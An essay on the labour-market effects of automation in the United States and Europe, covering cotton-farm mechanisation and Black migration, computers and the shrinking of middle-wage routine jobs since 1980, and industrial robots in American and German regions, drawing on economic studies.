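Between 1940 and 1970 the number of people working in agriculture fell from 9.5 million to 3.5 million, according to Infoplease's *Farm and Nonfarm Labor Force, 1940–2005*. Nonfarm employment rose from 38.0 million to 75.2 million, or about six new jobs for every farm job lost. Farm employment fell by an average 3.3% a year, slowly enough for much of the decline to come from workers retiring and young people choosing other work. Some kinds of farm work disappeared much faster. Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, found that hand-picking of cotton in 12 states fell by 9.3% a year between 1949 and 1964, about as fast as the number of British handloom weavers fell after 1833.

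### What the machines replaced

Tractors replaced horses and mules and some of the people who drove them. Farms had nearly a million tractors by 1930, most of them less than ten years old. By 1939 cars and tractors had freed about 60 million acres that had fed draught animals, so farmers could grow more crops just as prices were falling. Olmstead and Rhode write in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture* that many farms used horses and tractors side by side for years because early tractors could not do every job. They also found that large farms were more likely to buy tractors and that tractors encouraged larger farms. According to USDA figures, the number of farms fell from 6.8 million in 1935 to 3.7 million in 1959.

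On cotton farms, tractors could prepare the land, plant and cultivate, which cut the labour needed for those tasks by about 30%. But people still had to thin and weed the young plants and pick the crop in autumn. In 1948 International Harvester began mass-producing a picking machine whose moistened, barbed spindles turned among the plants and pulled out the cotton. From the late 1950s, weedkillers replaced most hand weeding.

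Grove and Heinicke's cost estimates show why the mechanical cotton picker reached some regions sooner than others. The estimates are in cents per pound of cleaned cotton, at 1960 prices.

| Region | Machine, 1949 | Hand, 1949 | Machine, 1964 | Hand, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 6.9 | 13.1 | 3.3 | 10.5 |
| Mississippi Delta states | 9.4 | 11.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Southeast | 11.1 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

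Western cotton growers, who had large, flat fields and dry harvests, were picking 10% of their crop by machine in 1951. Growers in the Southeast reached that level only in 1960 (Heinicke and Grove 2008), but they took just nine more years to reach 90%. Some plantation owners replaced pickers with machines only as the workers left, but the Southeast mechanised so quickly that owners there had little time to rely on natural turnover.

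### Tenants and sharecroppers

Plantation owners in the South divided much of their land into plots and let them to families for a year at a time. Fligstein (1983), in *The Transformation of Southern Agriculture and the Migration of Blacks and Whites*, describes the arrangements. A sharecropper worked 20 to 30 acres, supplied the labour and half the fertiliser, and gave the landlord half the crop. The landlord supplied the rest, including the house, tools and mules. A share tenant owned his tools and animals and kept two-thirds or three-quarters of the crop. Both usually bought food and supplies on credit, with the coming harvest as security.

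A landlord who wanted fewer workers could decline to renew a family's tenancy, and the family then lost its income, house and credit together. In 1920 about four in five Black farmers in the South were tenants of some kind, compared with fewer than half of white farmers.

The same system had slowed the spread of tractors. A planter who needed a family to pick cotton in autumn had to keep them all year, so he saved little by using a machine in spring. Once he grew less cotton or found another way to get it picked, he no longer had that reason to keep the family.

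### When the workers left first

Economists and historians disagree about whether machines pushed people off the land or better pay elsewhere drew them away. Either could cause the same fall in farm employment, but it helps to know whether workers left before or after the machines arrived, and what happened to farm wages. Wages should rise if farmers are losing workers to better jobs, and should be held down if workers replaced by machines are competing for the remaining work.

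In one case, workers clearly left before farms mechanized. In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees and flooded 26,000 square miles. White planters controlled many of the relief camps, where guards forced Black refugees to work and beat some who tried to leave. Many families went north instead of returning to the plantations. Hornbeck and Naidu (2012), in *When the Levee Breaks*, found that by 1930 the Black share of the population had fallen 14% in flooded counties relative to similar counties nearby, and it stayed lower until at least 1970. Black residents of flooded counties were also about 14 percentage points more likely to leave their county during the 1920s, while white residents were no more likely to leave.

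Planters in the flooded counties first bought more mules and horses. By 1940 they had invested much more in machinery than planters in the other counties, and their farms kept growing. The gap in machinery probably did not arise just because planters replaced equipment destroyed in the flood with better machines. Most equipment bought in 1927 would have worn out by 1935, and the gap kept widening after that. Counties near other Southern rivers, which had no such flood, did not show the same changes.

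Land values in the flooded counties did not rise sharply when the workers left, so landowners had good reason to want them back. These counties provide strong evidence that a shortage of workers can lead farms to adopt machines, but they do not show that higher wages elsewhere drew workers out of the rest of the South, since these families left after a disaster and brutal treatment.

### Federal payments and evictions

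By 1932 cotton sold for six cents a pound and growers were going into debt. The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 paid farmers to plant less. Landlords were supposed to keep the same number of tenants and share the money with them, but a tenant who felt cheated had to complain to a local committee made up mostly of planters. In 1935 officials in Washington tried to stop landlords from evicting tenants, and the head of the programme had those officials removed.

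Fligstein argues that the payments led landlords to plant less cotton, buy tractors and dismiss tenants. He tested this on 741 cotton counties, where the average county lost 33% of its Black tenants and 12% of its white tenants during the 1930s, while its number of tractors more than doubled. Counties that received more money cut their cotton acreage more, and those that cut more acreage lost more tenants. Tractors had a small effect on the number of Black tenants and no detectable effect on the number of white tenants. He concluded that machines were only a minor cause of migration in that decade.

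His figures support the link between payments and evictions better than the claim that payments financed tractors, because payments explained only about 7% of the differences in tractor growth. He also measured payments in total dollars per county. Counties with the most cotton received the most money, but they had also suffered most from falling cotton prices, so some of their tenants might have had to leave even without a federal programme.

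### When the cities had no jobs

During the 1920s millions of people left farms for towns. The Depression reversed the flow, and the farm population rose by two million between 1930 and 1933, even though farm prices had collapsed.

Boone and Wilse-Samson tracked migration by linking the census records of 9.3 million men in 1930 and 1940 and by using a 1940 census question about where people had lived in 1935. Farms on level land were much more likely to have tractors, so the researchers used the steepness of each county's land to measure how well it suited machines. Between 1930 and 1935, the farm population grew about 5% more in counties whose average slope was ten percentage points steeper. Farm residents in flatter counties were more likely to leave their county but no more likely to leave farming. Many moved to poorer, hillier farms.

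Families in steep counties grew more vegetables for their own use and relied more on family labour, while the number of hired workers did not rise noticeably. By 1937 these counties also had higher unemployment. Places with many tenants lost people, while places where farmers owned their land gained people, which suggests that a family needed relatives or its own land to rely on.

Steepness affects farm size and sales as well as tractor use, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tractors. The linked records also leave out women. But the 1930s were the only decade between 1860 and 1940 in which steep counties gained population relative to flat ones, so the Depression very probably changed where displaced farm workers went. Feigenbaum and Gross found something similar for telephone operators, whose successors did worse in the cities that the Depression hit hardest.

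### Pushed or pulled from the cotton fields

After the war, the cities had jobs. Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev concluded in 1986 that higher factory wages accounted for 79% of the decline in hand-picking and cheaper machines for 21%, which would mean most pickers had left for something better. But Grove and Heinicke pointed out that pay for picking, adjusted for prices, fell by 31% between 1949 and 1964. If better jobs had been the main reason hand-picking declined, pay should have risen.

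They made new estimates of the cost of picking cotton by machine and by hand, then asked how much of the yearly decline each cause could explain. The answer depended on how they treated cotton yields, which were rising fast. Peterson and Kislev had assumed that higher yields made picking more attractive to workers but did not increase growers' demand for pickers.

| Version of the estimate | Explained by cheaper machines | Explained by better pay elsewhere |
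|---|---|---|
| Yields affect both growers and workers | 47% | 4% |
| Yields affect workers only | 10% | 26% |
| Single combined equation | 56% | −7% |
| Combined equation, allowing for unusual years | 65% | −4% |

The shares do not add up to 100% because other causes mattered and rising yields had the opposite effect. One other cause was the Soil Bank, which paid farmers in 1956–1958 and 1964 to plant grass instead of crops such as cotton. In those years hand-picking fell more than one and a half times as fast as usual.

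Grove and Heinicke have the better case, because a heavier crop needs more picking and because pay fell. But the negative figures would mean that better pay elsewhere kept people in the cotton fields, which makes little sense. Yields and outside wages rose together, so the estimates probably understate the pull of other jobs. Peterson and Kislev also started in 1930, so their period includes the war, when factories and the army took many workers from the fields. The historian Gavin Wright's summary, that workers were pulled off the farms in the 1940s and pushed off in the 1950s, fits the evidence well.

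Some cotton pickers who lost their jobs to machines stayed where they were or moved to small towns. Heinicke estimated that the mechanical cotton picker alone caused at most a quarter of Black migration in the 1950s.

### Which jobs Black workers could take

White planters had long used the law to keep Black workers from leaving. Some Southern laws forbade planters to hire each other's workers, and others made it a crime to be unemployed and homeless. Southern politicians also underfunded Black schools, partly to discourage people from moving away. Black pickers who lost their work therefore had less schooling than many of the people they competed with for new jobs, and segregation closed much of the better-paid work in the South to them. Employers elsewhere also discriminated, as AT&T did when it hired telephone operators.

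Few Black tenants could buy land. Between 1930 and 1950, the number of white farm owners in the South rose by about 160,000 and the number of Black owners by about 8,000. During the Depression, two-thirds of the Black men who left towns in the North and West for farms went to the South, compared with 5% of the white men who made such moves. For Black families, taking refuge on a relative's farm often meant returning to the segregation that many had left.

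Moving north raised pay for many Black workers. Grove and Heinicke cite James Heckman's finding that before 1965 Black workers made little economic progress within any one region, so moving was one of the few ways to get ahead. But migration from the rural South increased segregation in Northern cities, where Black families already had poor schools and housing. The gap between Black and white unemployment also widened.

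### Who gained and who lost

Consumers gained from cheaper and more plentiful farm goods. Each farm worker supplied nearly three times as many people in 1959 as in 1920. *In the Long Run* (Torgerson 2003) attributes the fall in farming's share of jobs after 1948 largely to such productivity gains, which came from fertilisers, pesticides and better breeds as well as machines. Western cotton growers gained most from the mechanical picker, which by 1964 cost them less than a third as much as hand labour. Not all landowners gained. Many farmers lost their land to debt in the 1920s, when the number of white owners in the South fell by 26% and the number of Black owners by 33%, and Southeastern growers later lost business to the West.

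Many migrants earned more than they could have on a plantation. Their children grew up outside the tenant system, though often in crowded, segregated neighbourhoods. Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie have argued that mechanisation also helped Black Southerners because planters no longer needed cheap field labour, which gave Southern politicians less reason to block federal welfare programmes and civil rights laws.

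Those who stayed behind often had the fewest prospects elsewhere. Migrants tended to have more schooling and greater earning power. Older tenants were probably less likely to leave because they had fewer working years in which to recover the cost of a move. In 2003 Grove and Heinicke wrote that the old cotton belt still had some of the country's worst rural poverty.

Government help went almost entirely to the growers. In 1946 Congress doubled funding for agricultural research, which helped develop the machines, chemicals and plant varieties that ended hand labour in cotton. Proposals to retrain displaced farm workers or help them move never became law.

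## Computers and middle-wage jobs since 1980

Many Americans who left farming after the Second World War, or their children, found work in factories and offices. From the 1980s, firms began using computers and computer-controlled machines to do much of that work. Employment still grew from about 99 million people in 1980 to 151 million in 2016, but the real hourly pay of men without a high-school diploma fell by about 15%. *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) attributes more than half of that fall to automation.

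### Why computers take over routine tasks

In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane explained which tasks computers would take over. Computers then did only what programmers told them to do, so they could take over a task only if someone could write down every step. Programmers can do that for matching payments to invoices, adding up a payroll or guiding a drill along a fixed path. Tasks like these, which follow explicit rules, are called routine, and a routine job consists mostly of them. As computers became cheaper, firms had less reason to pay people for this work.

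Routine work can be difficult. A bookkeeper needs training, and few people can add long columns of figures without a mistake. Many tasks that almost anyone can do, such as clearing a table or calming an upset patient, are much harder to write down as rules than bookkeeping. Autor, Levy and Murnane expected computers to have little direct effect on such tasks. They expected demand for analysis, management and persuasion to rise, because people who do this work rely on information, which computers made easier to get.

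"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003) used American data from 1960 to 1998 to test the idea that computers replace workers in routine tasks. Industries that invested more in computers moved further away from those tasks. The paper estimated that this shift could explain about 60% of the growth after 1970 in demand for college graduates relative to other workers. Almost half of that came from changes in what people did within the same occupation, which a count of job titles would miss.

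Routine jobs in offices and factories mostly paid mid-level wages, while analysis and management paid well and cleaning, serving and caring paid badly. If computers took over routine tasks, employment should have grown at the top and bottom of the pay scale and shrunk in between. Restrepo contrasts this pattern with the effect of weaving machines, which took work from skilled artisans.

### The shrinking middle

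*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) gives each occupational group's share of American employment in 1980 and the average change in that share per decade up to 2018. The 2018 shares below are calculated from those two figures. Pay is adjusted for inflation.

| Occupations | Typical hourly pay, 1980 | Share of employment, 1980 | Share of employment, 2018 | Pay growth per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
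| Managers | $22 | 12.6% | 16.6% | 9% |
| Professionals, financial and advertising sales | $20 | 16.0% | 22.3% | 7% |
| Technicians, police and firefighters | $18 | 4.4% | 5.7% | 9% |
| Construction workers and mechanics | $18 | 9.2% | 7.3% | 1% |
| Production workers | $16 | 16.6% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Transport workers | $15 | 6.9% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Other sales workers | $14 | 5.8% | 5.2% | 3% |
| Clerical workers | $14 | 16.2% | 12.5% | 4% |
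| Cleaners and guards | $11 | 3.5% | 4.2% | 3% |
| Health aides and assistants | $10 | 1.5% | 2.8% | 5% |
| Farm workers and miners | $9 | 3.0% | 1.4% | 8% |
| Personal service workers | $9 | 4.3% | 6.7% | 4% |

Production and clerical workers together fell from a third of employment to about a fifth. Managers, professionals and technicians gained nearly 12 percentage points, and the three low-paid service groups gained about four. Most of the growth was in high-paid jobs, although people without a degree were more likely to find work in low-paid ones. Maarten Goos and Alan Manning found a similar pattern in Britain, and later studies found it in other rich countries.

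Some of this could have happened without computers, because factories also moved production abroad and ageing populations need more care. But the content of jobs changed as Autor, Levy and Murnane's account predicts. Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of the tasks in each American occupation in 1977 and 2018, and used a language model to sort the tasks into types. About 66% of the tasks that disappeared were routine, compared with 17% of the new tasks. Routine tasks fell from half of all listed tasks to a third. The change in the work people did was smaller, because some routine occupations employ many people. Weighted by employment, the routine share of tasks fell only from 42% to 36%.

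Changes in pay fit this account less well. Lawrence Mishel and two colleagues argued in 2013 that shifts in employment between occupations explained little of the rise in wage inequality. Clerical pay, for example, rose by about 4% a decade while clerical workers' share of employment was shrinking. Still, demand for less-educated workers does seem to have weakened. Autor (2024), in *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise*, notes that the real wages of workers without a college degree fell after 1980 even though these workers were becoming scarcer relative to graduates, which should have raised their pay if demand had held steady.

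### Measuring who lost tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo avoided part of the problem by following groups of people instead of occupations. If a machinist loses his job and takes a lower-paid one as a security guard, the average pay of the remaining machinists may not change, but the average pay of men of his age and education falls.

They divided American workers into 500 groups by sex, education, age, race and whether they were immigrants. No survey asks people which tasks they have lost to machines, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated each group's losses from three pieces of information:

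- how much of its pay the group earned in each industry
- how much it relied on routine jobs there, compared with the industry's average worker
- how far automation had reduced the labour share in that industry

Suppose two groups of workers each earn 40% of their pay in car-making and 60% in shops, and automation has cut the labour share by 30% in car-making and 5% in shops. The first group, who have no college education, rely on routine jobs 1.5 times as much as the average worker in car-making and as much as the average worker in shops. They lose 0.4 × 1.5 × 30% = 18% of their tasks to automation in car-making and 0.6 × 1 × 5% = 3% to automation in shops, a total of 21%. The second group, who have degrees, rely on routine jobs a quarter as much as the average worker in car-making and half as much in shops. They lose 3% and 1.5%, a total of 4.5%.

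Acemoglu and Restrepo's calculation assumes that machines can take over only routine tasks, and that every group in an industry loses its routine tasks at the same rate. It also requires an estimate of how much of the fall in each industry's labour share was due to automation. They first attributed all of it to automation. They then counted only the part they could predict from data on the adoption of robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery in 49 industries. Adoption accounted for 45% of the changes in industries' labour shares between 1987 and 2016. They prefer this version because it is based on machines that firms bought.

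Groups that lost more tasks did worse on either measure. Task losses explained 50–70% of the changes in pay differences between groups from 1980 to 2016. The usual rival explanation, that technology made educated workers more productive, accounted for about 10%. Employment also fell in the groups that lost more tasks.

These comparisons show only that some groups fell behind others. Cheaper production may have raised everyone's pay, and a comparison between groups cannot detect a gain they all shared. To estimate whether anybody became poorer, Acemoglu and Restrepo built a model of the whole economy that included this gain, the growth and decline of industries, and what they call ripple effects. For example, a displaced machine operator who applies for work as a driver competes with existing drivers and holds down their pay.

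In the full model, automation explains about half of the change in the wage structure and 80% of the rise in college graduates' pay relative to other workers' pay. It reduced the real wages of men without a high-school diploma by 8.8% and of women without one by 2.3%. Workers with postgraduate degrees and women with college degrees lost few tasks to automation, and their pay rose.

In the model, automation raised total factor productivity by only 3.4% over 36 years, or less than 0.1% a year. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat large losses alongside such a small gain as evidence for their explanation. A tool that makes engineers more productive also benefits people who work with engineers or buy what they make, so it should raise the pay of less educated workers too. If such tools had caused the large changes in American pay, productivity should have grown much faster than it did.

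### Unions, imports and the minimum wage

As automation spread after 1980, American trade unions lost members, imports from China grew and a few large firms came to dominate some industries. Any of these changes could lower an industry's labour share and so be miscounted as automation. The same risk applies to Acemoglu and Restrepo's earlier estimates.

When Acemoglu and Restrepo added measures of all three to their comparison, the link between task losses and pay did not weaken, and none of the three seemed to have had much effect on the wage structure. Moving tasks abroad affected pay in much the same way as automating them, but accounted for a smaller share of the change.

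The reply is fairly convincing on imports, since much of the fall in the least educated men's pay came before the mid-1990s, when China still sold little to the United States. It is less convincing on unions, because a strong union can also raise pay at nonunion firms that want to keep unions out, and an industry's membership figures do not capture this effect. The effects of unions and automation are also hard to separate if a weak union makes it easier for a firm to install machines.

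The minimum wage raises a similar problem. The federal minimum stayed at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990 while prices rose by more than 40%, so its real value fell sharply. In one version of their analysis, Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed a group's pay growth to depend on its initial pay. This should capture part of the effect, because a falling minimum mostly hurts low-paid groups. But it cannot separate the effect of the minimum from other changes that affected those groups in the same years.

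Another weakness is that the pay changes are measured from 1980, but the data on industries' labour shares start in 1987 and the data on robots in 1993. The pay changes therefore include the early 1980s, when the least educated men were losing ground quickly, but the measure of automation does not.

The evidence that automation widened pay gaps is strong because the result holds across hundreds of groups and two ways of measuring task losses. The estimate that automation cut the real pay of men without a diploma by 8.8% is less certain because it depends on the model's assumptions about cost savings and how easily workers can replace one another.

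### Two kinds of clerk

Jobs within a group that lost on average fared very differently. Autor and Thompson begin with two routine jobs that computers transformed. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, and inventory clerks checked stock, compiled lists and worked out prices.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 1980 | 1,620,000 | 538,000 |
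| Jobs in 2018 | 1,110,000 | 1,480,000 |
| Real hourly pay in 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Real hourly pay in 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

The number of accounting clerks fell by almost a third, while the pay of those who remained rose by 39%. The number of inventory clerks nearly tripled, and their pay fell by 13%.

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks computers took over. Accounting software automated basic bookkeeping, the easier part of the job, and left accounting clerks with problems that needed judgement and training. Fewer people could do that work, so it paid more. For inventory clerks, computers took over the difficult tasks, such as compiling inventories and working out prices. Almost anyone could do the remaining counting, weighing and shelving, so employers could hire more people for less money.

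The argument assumes that each clerk must do every task that machines cannot. If firms could separate the difficult accounting problems from the rest, clerks who found them too hard could keep the easier work. A clerk who can do the hardest task can also do the easiest, but not the other way round. Autor and Thompson also write in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) that the effects of automation depend on which tasks it removes as well as how many.

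Autor and Thompson then looked for the same pattern in 303 occupations. They measured how much expertise a task needs by how rare the words in its official description were, on the theory that a word like "conduit" usually belongs to a specialised trade. The measure predicts pay quite well. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely scores vary) paid about 18% more in 1980 and 36% more in 2018. The measure works badly for managers, whose descriptions are full of vague phrases such as "prepare plans".

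| Change in the occupation's tasks | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by a tenth of a standard deviation | +1.8% | −5% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

Adding tasks to an occupation raised both its pay and its employment, while requiring more expertise raised pay but reduced employment. An occupation can therefore grow while its pay falls, as inventory work did.

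These are correlations, so Autor and Thompson also tried to predict the changes from what each job involved in 1977. They worked out how the expertise a job required would change if it lost all its routine tasks. Pay later rose relative to other occupations where losing those tasks would leave harder work, and fell where it would leave easier work. This helps explain why Mishel and others had found no consistent fall in the pay of routine jobs.

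The evidence on employment is weaker. In this second test, required expertise had a clear effect on the number of jobs only after Autor and Thompson left out four occupations that had almost collapsed, including telephone operators. Their theory assumes that some tasks always remain for people to do, so it does not apply to a job that machines take over almost completely. They also acknowledge another possible reason for the loss of accounting clerks, which is that employers needed fewer of them once each clerk could handle many more accounts.

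Accounting clerks' average pay rose, but this could have happened without individual clerks getting raises. If an office has two clerks, one earning $12 an hour and the other $18, and the lower-paid clerk leaves, average pay rises from $15 to $18 although nobody earns more than before. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in pay from changes in who held the jobs, but their data were not precise enough.

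### What happened to the workers themselves

The economist Guido Matias Cortes followed individual Americans through a long-running household survey from 1976 to 2007. The most able routine workers, judging by their pay, tended to move up into professional and managerial jobs, while the least able tended to move into cleaning, serving and other manual work. Those who stayed in routine jobs had slower wage growth than people who stayed in any other kind of work. Workers who moved into manual jobs took a pay cut at first, but over the following decade their wages grew faster than those of workers who stayed in routine jobs.

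Staying in a declining occupation was therefore costly even for people who never lost a job, as it had been for Britain's handloom weavers. But Cortes's comparison of movers and stayers may overstate the gains from moving, because workers choose whether to move, and those who leave a factory for a better job may have had skills or contacts that their colleagues lacked.

Better evidence on the average loss comes from Sweden. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Individual consequences of occupational decline*, used government records to follow workers whose occupations shrank between 1986 and 2013. Test scores for cognitive and other skills let them compare workers of similar ability. They also used employment forecasts for each occupation to focus on unexpected declines, since workers who expect an occupation to shrink may never join it.

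Occupational decline cost the average worker no more than 2–5% of total earnings over 28 years, or about seven to seventeen months' pay. The loss came partly from lower earnings while working and partly from fewer years in work and more time in unemployment and retraining. Workers who had been among the lowest paid in their occupation lost up to 8–11%, or roughly two to three years' pay.

The average loss is small because it covers everyone who started in a declining occupation, including people who would soon have changed jobs anyway. Edin and colleagues also studied occupations that declined for any reason, not just because of computers. Sweden offered displaced workers more retraining and income support than the United States did, so American losses may have been larger.

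If an occupation loses a third of its jobs, its best-paid workers may keep theirs or easily find others, while its lowest-paid workers have the least savings and the fewest alternatives. In Sweden, the lowest-paid workers within each occupation lost at least twice as large a share of their earnings as the average worker did, so even a generous welfare state did not spread the loss evenly.

### Who got the new work

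Most of the new jobs that paid well went to people with degrees. Autor and three co-authors tracked new work through the job titles that the Census Bureau has added to its official list. They reported in 2024 that most American workers are now in specialties that did not exist in 1940. From 1940 to 1980, new titles appeared mainly in middle-paid factory and clerical occupations. After 1980, they appeared mainly in well-paid professional work, with a smaller number in low-paid services.

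A typist or machine operator who lost a job in 1985 would have found it hard to enter the professions. According to Autor and Thompson, 62% of professionals had a college degree in 1980, compared with 10% of clerical workers and 4% of production workers. Abstract tasks, such as analysis and problem-solving, made up 77% of the tasks that occupations added over the next four decades. Adão and colleagues found that the growth in the occupations that computers favoured came mostly from men under 30.

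Women were among the main winners. Between 1980 and 2018, their average real pay rose by about 40%, compared with about 16% for men. The expertise their jobs required also rose more than twice as fast as it did for men. These gains came largely from more women finishing college and entering professional work. The women who gained were often not the ones who had lost clerical jobs.

New work can pay more than similar existing work. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the scarcity of people who already know how to do it. They found that new work often appears when demand jumps in a particular place and period, as it did when factories were built in the United States during the Second World War. These plants seem to have helped local workers move into better-paid jobs that required more expertise, according to the MIT Stone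 Center's summary of the research.

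## Industrial robots in America and Europe since 1990

Computers entered almost every kind of job, so it is hard to separate their effects from other changes after 1980. Industrial robots are easier to study because they do a few kinds of work in a few industries, and the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counts them. It defines an industrial robot as a machine that runs automatically, can be reprogrammed and can do several manual tasks, such as welding, painting, assembly and packing. This definition excludes a power loom, which only weaves.

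The number of robots in the United States and western Europe roughly quadrupled between 1993 and 2007. Carmakers owned 38% of them and electronics firms 15%. Manufacturers in different countries bought similar machines, but their workers had different unions, labour laws and training. American areas more exposed to robots lost jobs and pay relative to other areas. In Germany total employment did not fall, but fewer young people found factory jobs.

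### Estimating how many robots each area gained

Nobody recorded the number of robots in each American town, so Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, estimated the number in each of 722 commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work.

They first measured how many robots each of 19 industries added per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. They then subtracted the robots that an industry would have added just by growing. If carmakers started with 10 robots per thousand workers and their output grew by 20%, two extra robots would only keep pace with output. If the carmakers added 22, the adjusted increase would be 20.

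Acemoglu and Restrepo then multiplied each industry's increase by its share of local jobs and added up the results. Suppose the adjusted increase was 20 robots per thousand workers in car-making, 10 in plastics and zero elsewhere. A town with 10% of its workers in car-making and 5% in plastics would have an exposure of 0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.5 robots per thousand workers. A town with 1% in car-making and none in plastics would have an exposure of 0.2.

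Exposure alone cannot separate cause from effect. An American carmaker might buy robots because its union had won high wages, or delay buying them because of a recession in Detroit, and either event could also change local employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used only the part of American adoption that was predicted by adoption in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. A recession in Detroit does not make a Swedish carmaker buy robots, so if Swedish and American carmakers both bought them, the most likely reason is that robots had become better at making cars.

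This method would fail if something else had hurt the same industries on both sides of the Atlantic. Imports from China could have done this, but the manufacturers that bought the most robots tended to face less Chinese competition than others. Areas that later had high exposure to robots had also done no worse than others between 1970 and 1990.

### What one more robot did in the United States

| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Within the area | Across the country |
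|---|---|---|
| Share of the population with a job | −0.39 points | −0.2 points |
| Wages | −0.77% | −0.42% |
| Jobs lost per robot | about 6 | about 3.3 |

The national effect is smaller because people everywhere gain from cheaper cars and from the profits of firms that use robots. Wage income fell in the exposed areas, but other income did not change measurably, probably because many of the firms' owners lived elsewhere. The national figures come from a model of trade between areas, so they are less certain than the local ones.

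American industry added about one robot per thousand workers over these 14 years, or about 120,000 robots in an economy with about 120 million workers. These robots eliminated about 400,000 jobs. Private employers in the United States cut many times that number in an ordinary quarter.

The losses were heavy in a few places. Exposure to robots in Detroit was about nine robots per thousand workers higher than in West Palm Beach, Florida. Factory workers in routine manual jobs lost the most, but employment also fell in construction, shops and personal services, whose customers had less to spend. About three-quarters of the people left without work were no longer looking for it. More people claimed disability and retirement benefits, and house prices and rents fell. People moving away accounted for only about a quarter of the fall in employment.

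### How far to trust the American estimates

An area's share of jobs in car-making accounts for 67% of the differences in exposure to robots, so the estimated effect of robots could include the effects of anything else that hurt car towns. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this by measuring robots in car-making separately from all others. One more car-making robot per thousand workers cut the share of people in work by 0.46 percentage points, and one more robot of any other kind cut it by 0.37 points, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The effect of the other robots on wages was less certain, and in some versions of the analysis they could not distinguish it from zero.

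Their estimate also allows for the decline of textiles, paper and printing, which bought few robots and lost many jobs for other reasons. Without that adjustment, the estimated effect on employment is about 30% smaller. An earlier draft by Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the national employment rate by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25% to 0.5%. The published figures fall within these ranges.

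Other researchers have found smaller losses or none. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020), in *Automation: A Guide for Policymakers*, reviewed eleven studies of technologies that might replace workers and found a substantial negative effect across all industries in only one, the American robot study. But several of the eleven followed individual firms, which can grow by taking customers from competitors. In Spain, for example, firms that bought robots added jobs while firms that did not buy them lost jobs.

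The results of later studies of American areas depend heavily on what counts as automation. Restrepo writes that Mann and Püttmann used patents to identify automation and found that exposed areas gained jobs. They counted any technology that could work independently, which included 90% of patents in computers and communications. Coelli and co-authors counted only inventions that could replace workers in existing tasks, and found that exposed areas lost jobs. Boustan and co-authors studied computer-controlled machine tools, which spread before robots did, and found fewer jobs in metalworking but no fall in total factory employment.

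There is good evidence that robots reduced jobs and pay in the most exposed areas compared with other areas. The number of jobs lost across the whole country is much less certain.

### Factory jobs and service jobs in Germany

German manufacturers used far more robots than American ones. Between 1994 and 2014 the average German district gained an estimated 4.6 robots per thousand workers. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues applied the American method to 402 districts and also followed individual workers through social security records.

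They found that each new robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs and added about 2 jobs elsewhere in the same district, leaving total employment almost unchanged. The 2017 draft, *German Robots*, put the loss at about 275,000 factory jobs, or almost 23% of the decline in German manufacturing employment over the period. Most of the new jobs were at firms that serve other businesses, such as computing, cleaning and security companies. Hotels, restaurants and hairdressers gained very few.

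These gains came almost entirely from robots in car-making. Robots in other industries reduced factory jobs by a similar amount, but there was little sign that they created work in services. The averages are also imprecise. Districts that make cars tend to have good and bad years together, so they provide less evidence than unrelated districts would. When Dauth and colleagues allowed for this, neither the loss of factory jobs nor the gain in other jobs was clearly different from zero.

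### Incumbents kept on, young people not hired

The table shows which groups accounted for the decline in German factory jobs, based on the estimates by Dauth and colleagues.

| Group | Change for every 100 factory jobs lost |
|---|---|
| Incumbents still at their original plant | +37 |
| Incumbents at another factory | −54 |
| People who started work after 1994 | −53 |
| People hired from other sectors, other regions or unemployment | −30 |

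Robots made existing factory workers more likely to stay with their employer but less likely to find a job at another factory. Together, the two changes account for only 17 of every 100 lost jobs. Most of the rest would have gone to newcomers. Similarly, young men in Victorian England stopped becoming bootmakers.

Dauth and colleagues followed about 720,000 people who worked in manufacturing in 1994. Over the next twenty years, a worker in an industry at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots spent 171 more days at their original plant than a worker in an industry at the 25th percentile. More than half of that additional time was in a different occupation. In the exposed districts, workers who stayed at their plant tended to move into occupations that paid better and involved less routine work.

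Robots hardly changed these workers' average earnings, but there were gains for those who stayed and losses for those who had to leave. Machine operators in highly exposed industries lost about 41% of a year's pay over the twenty years compared with those in less exposed industries, while managers, engineers and scientists may have gained a little.

Young people in exposed districts were more likely to take service jobs. They were also more likely to earn a degree and less likely to complete an apprenticeship, so some may have had better careers than they would have had in a factory. Steffen Müller and his co-authors studied German employers that adopted robots and found no fall in employment for any age group, with young workers benefiting most. Both findings can be true if employers with robots hired more young people while competitors without robots hired fewer. Müller and his co-authors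 also found that many more low-skilled workers left the employers that adopted robots and had to be replaced.

### How workers and owners divided the gains

In *German Robots*, Dauth and colleagues found that robots raised output per worker but not wages, so the labour share fell. They also concluded that incumbent workers had accepted lower wages in return for job security. The 2021 article found instead that workers who stayed at their plant earned more as they moved into new tasks. It still found no rise in the average wage across exposed districts.

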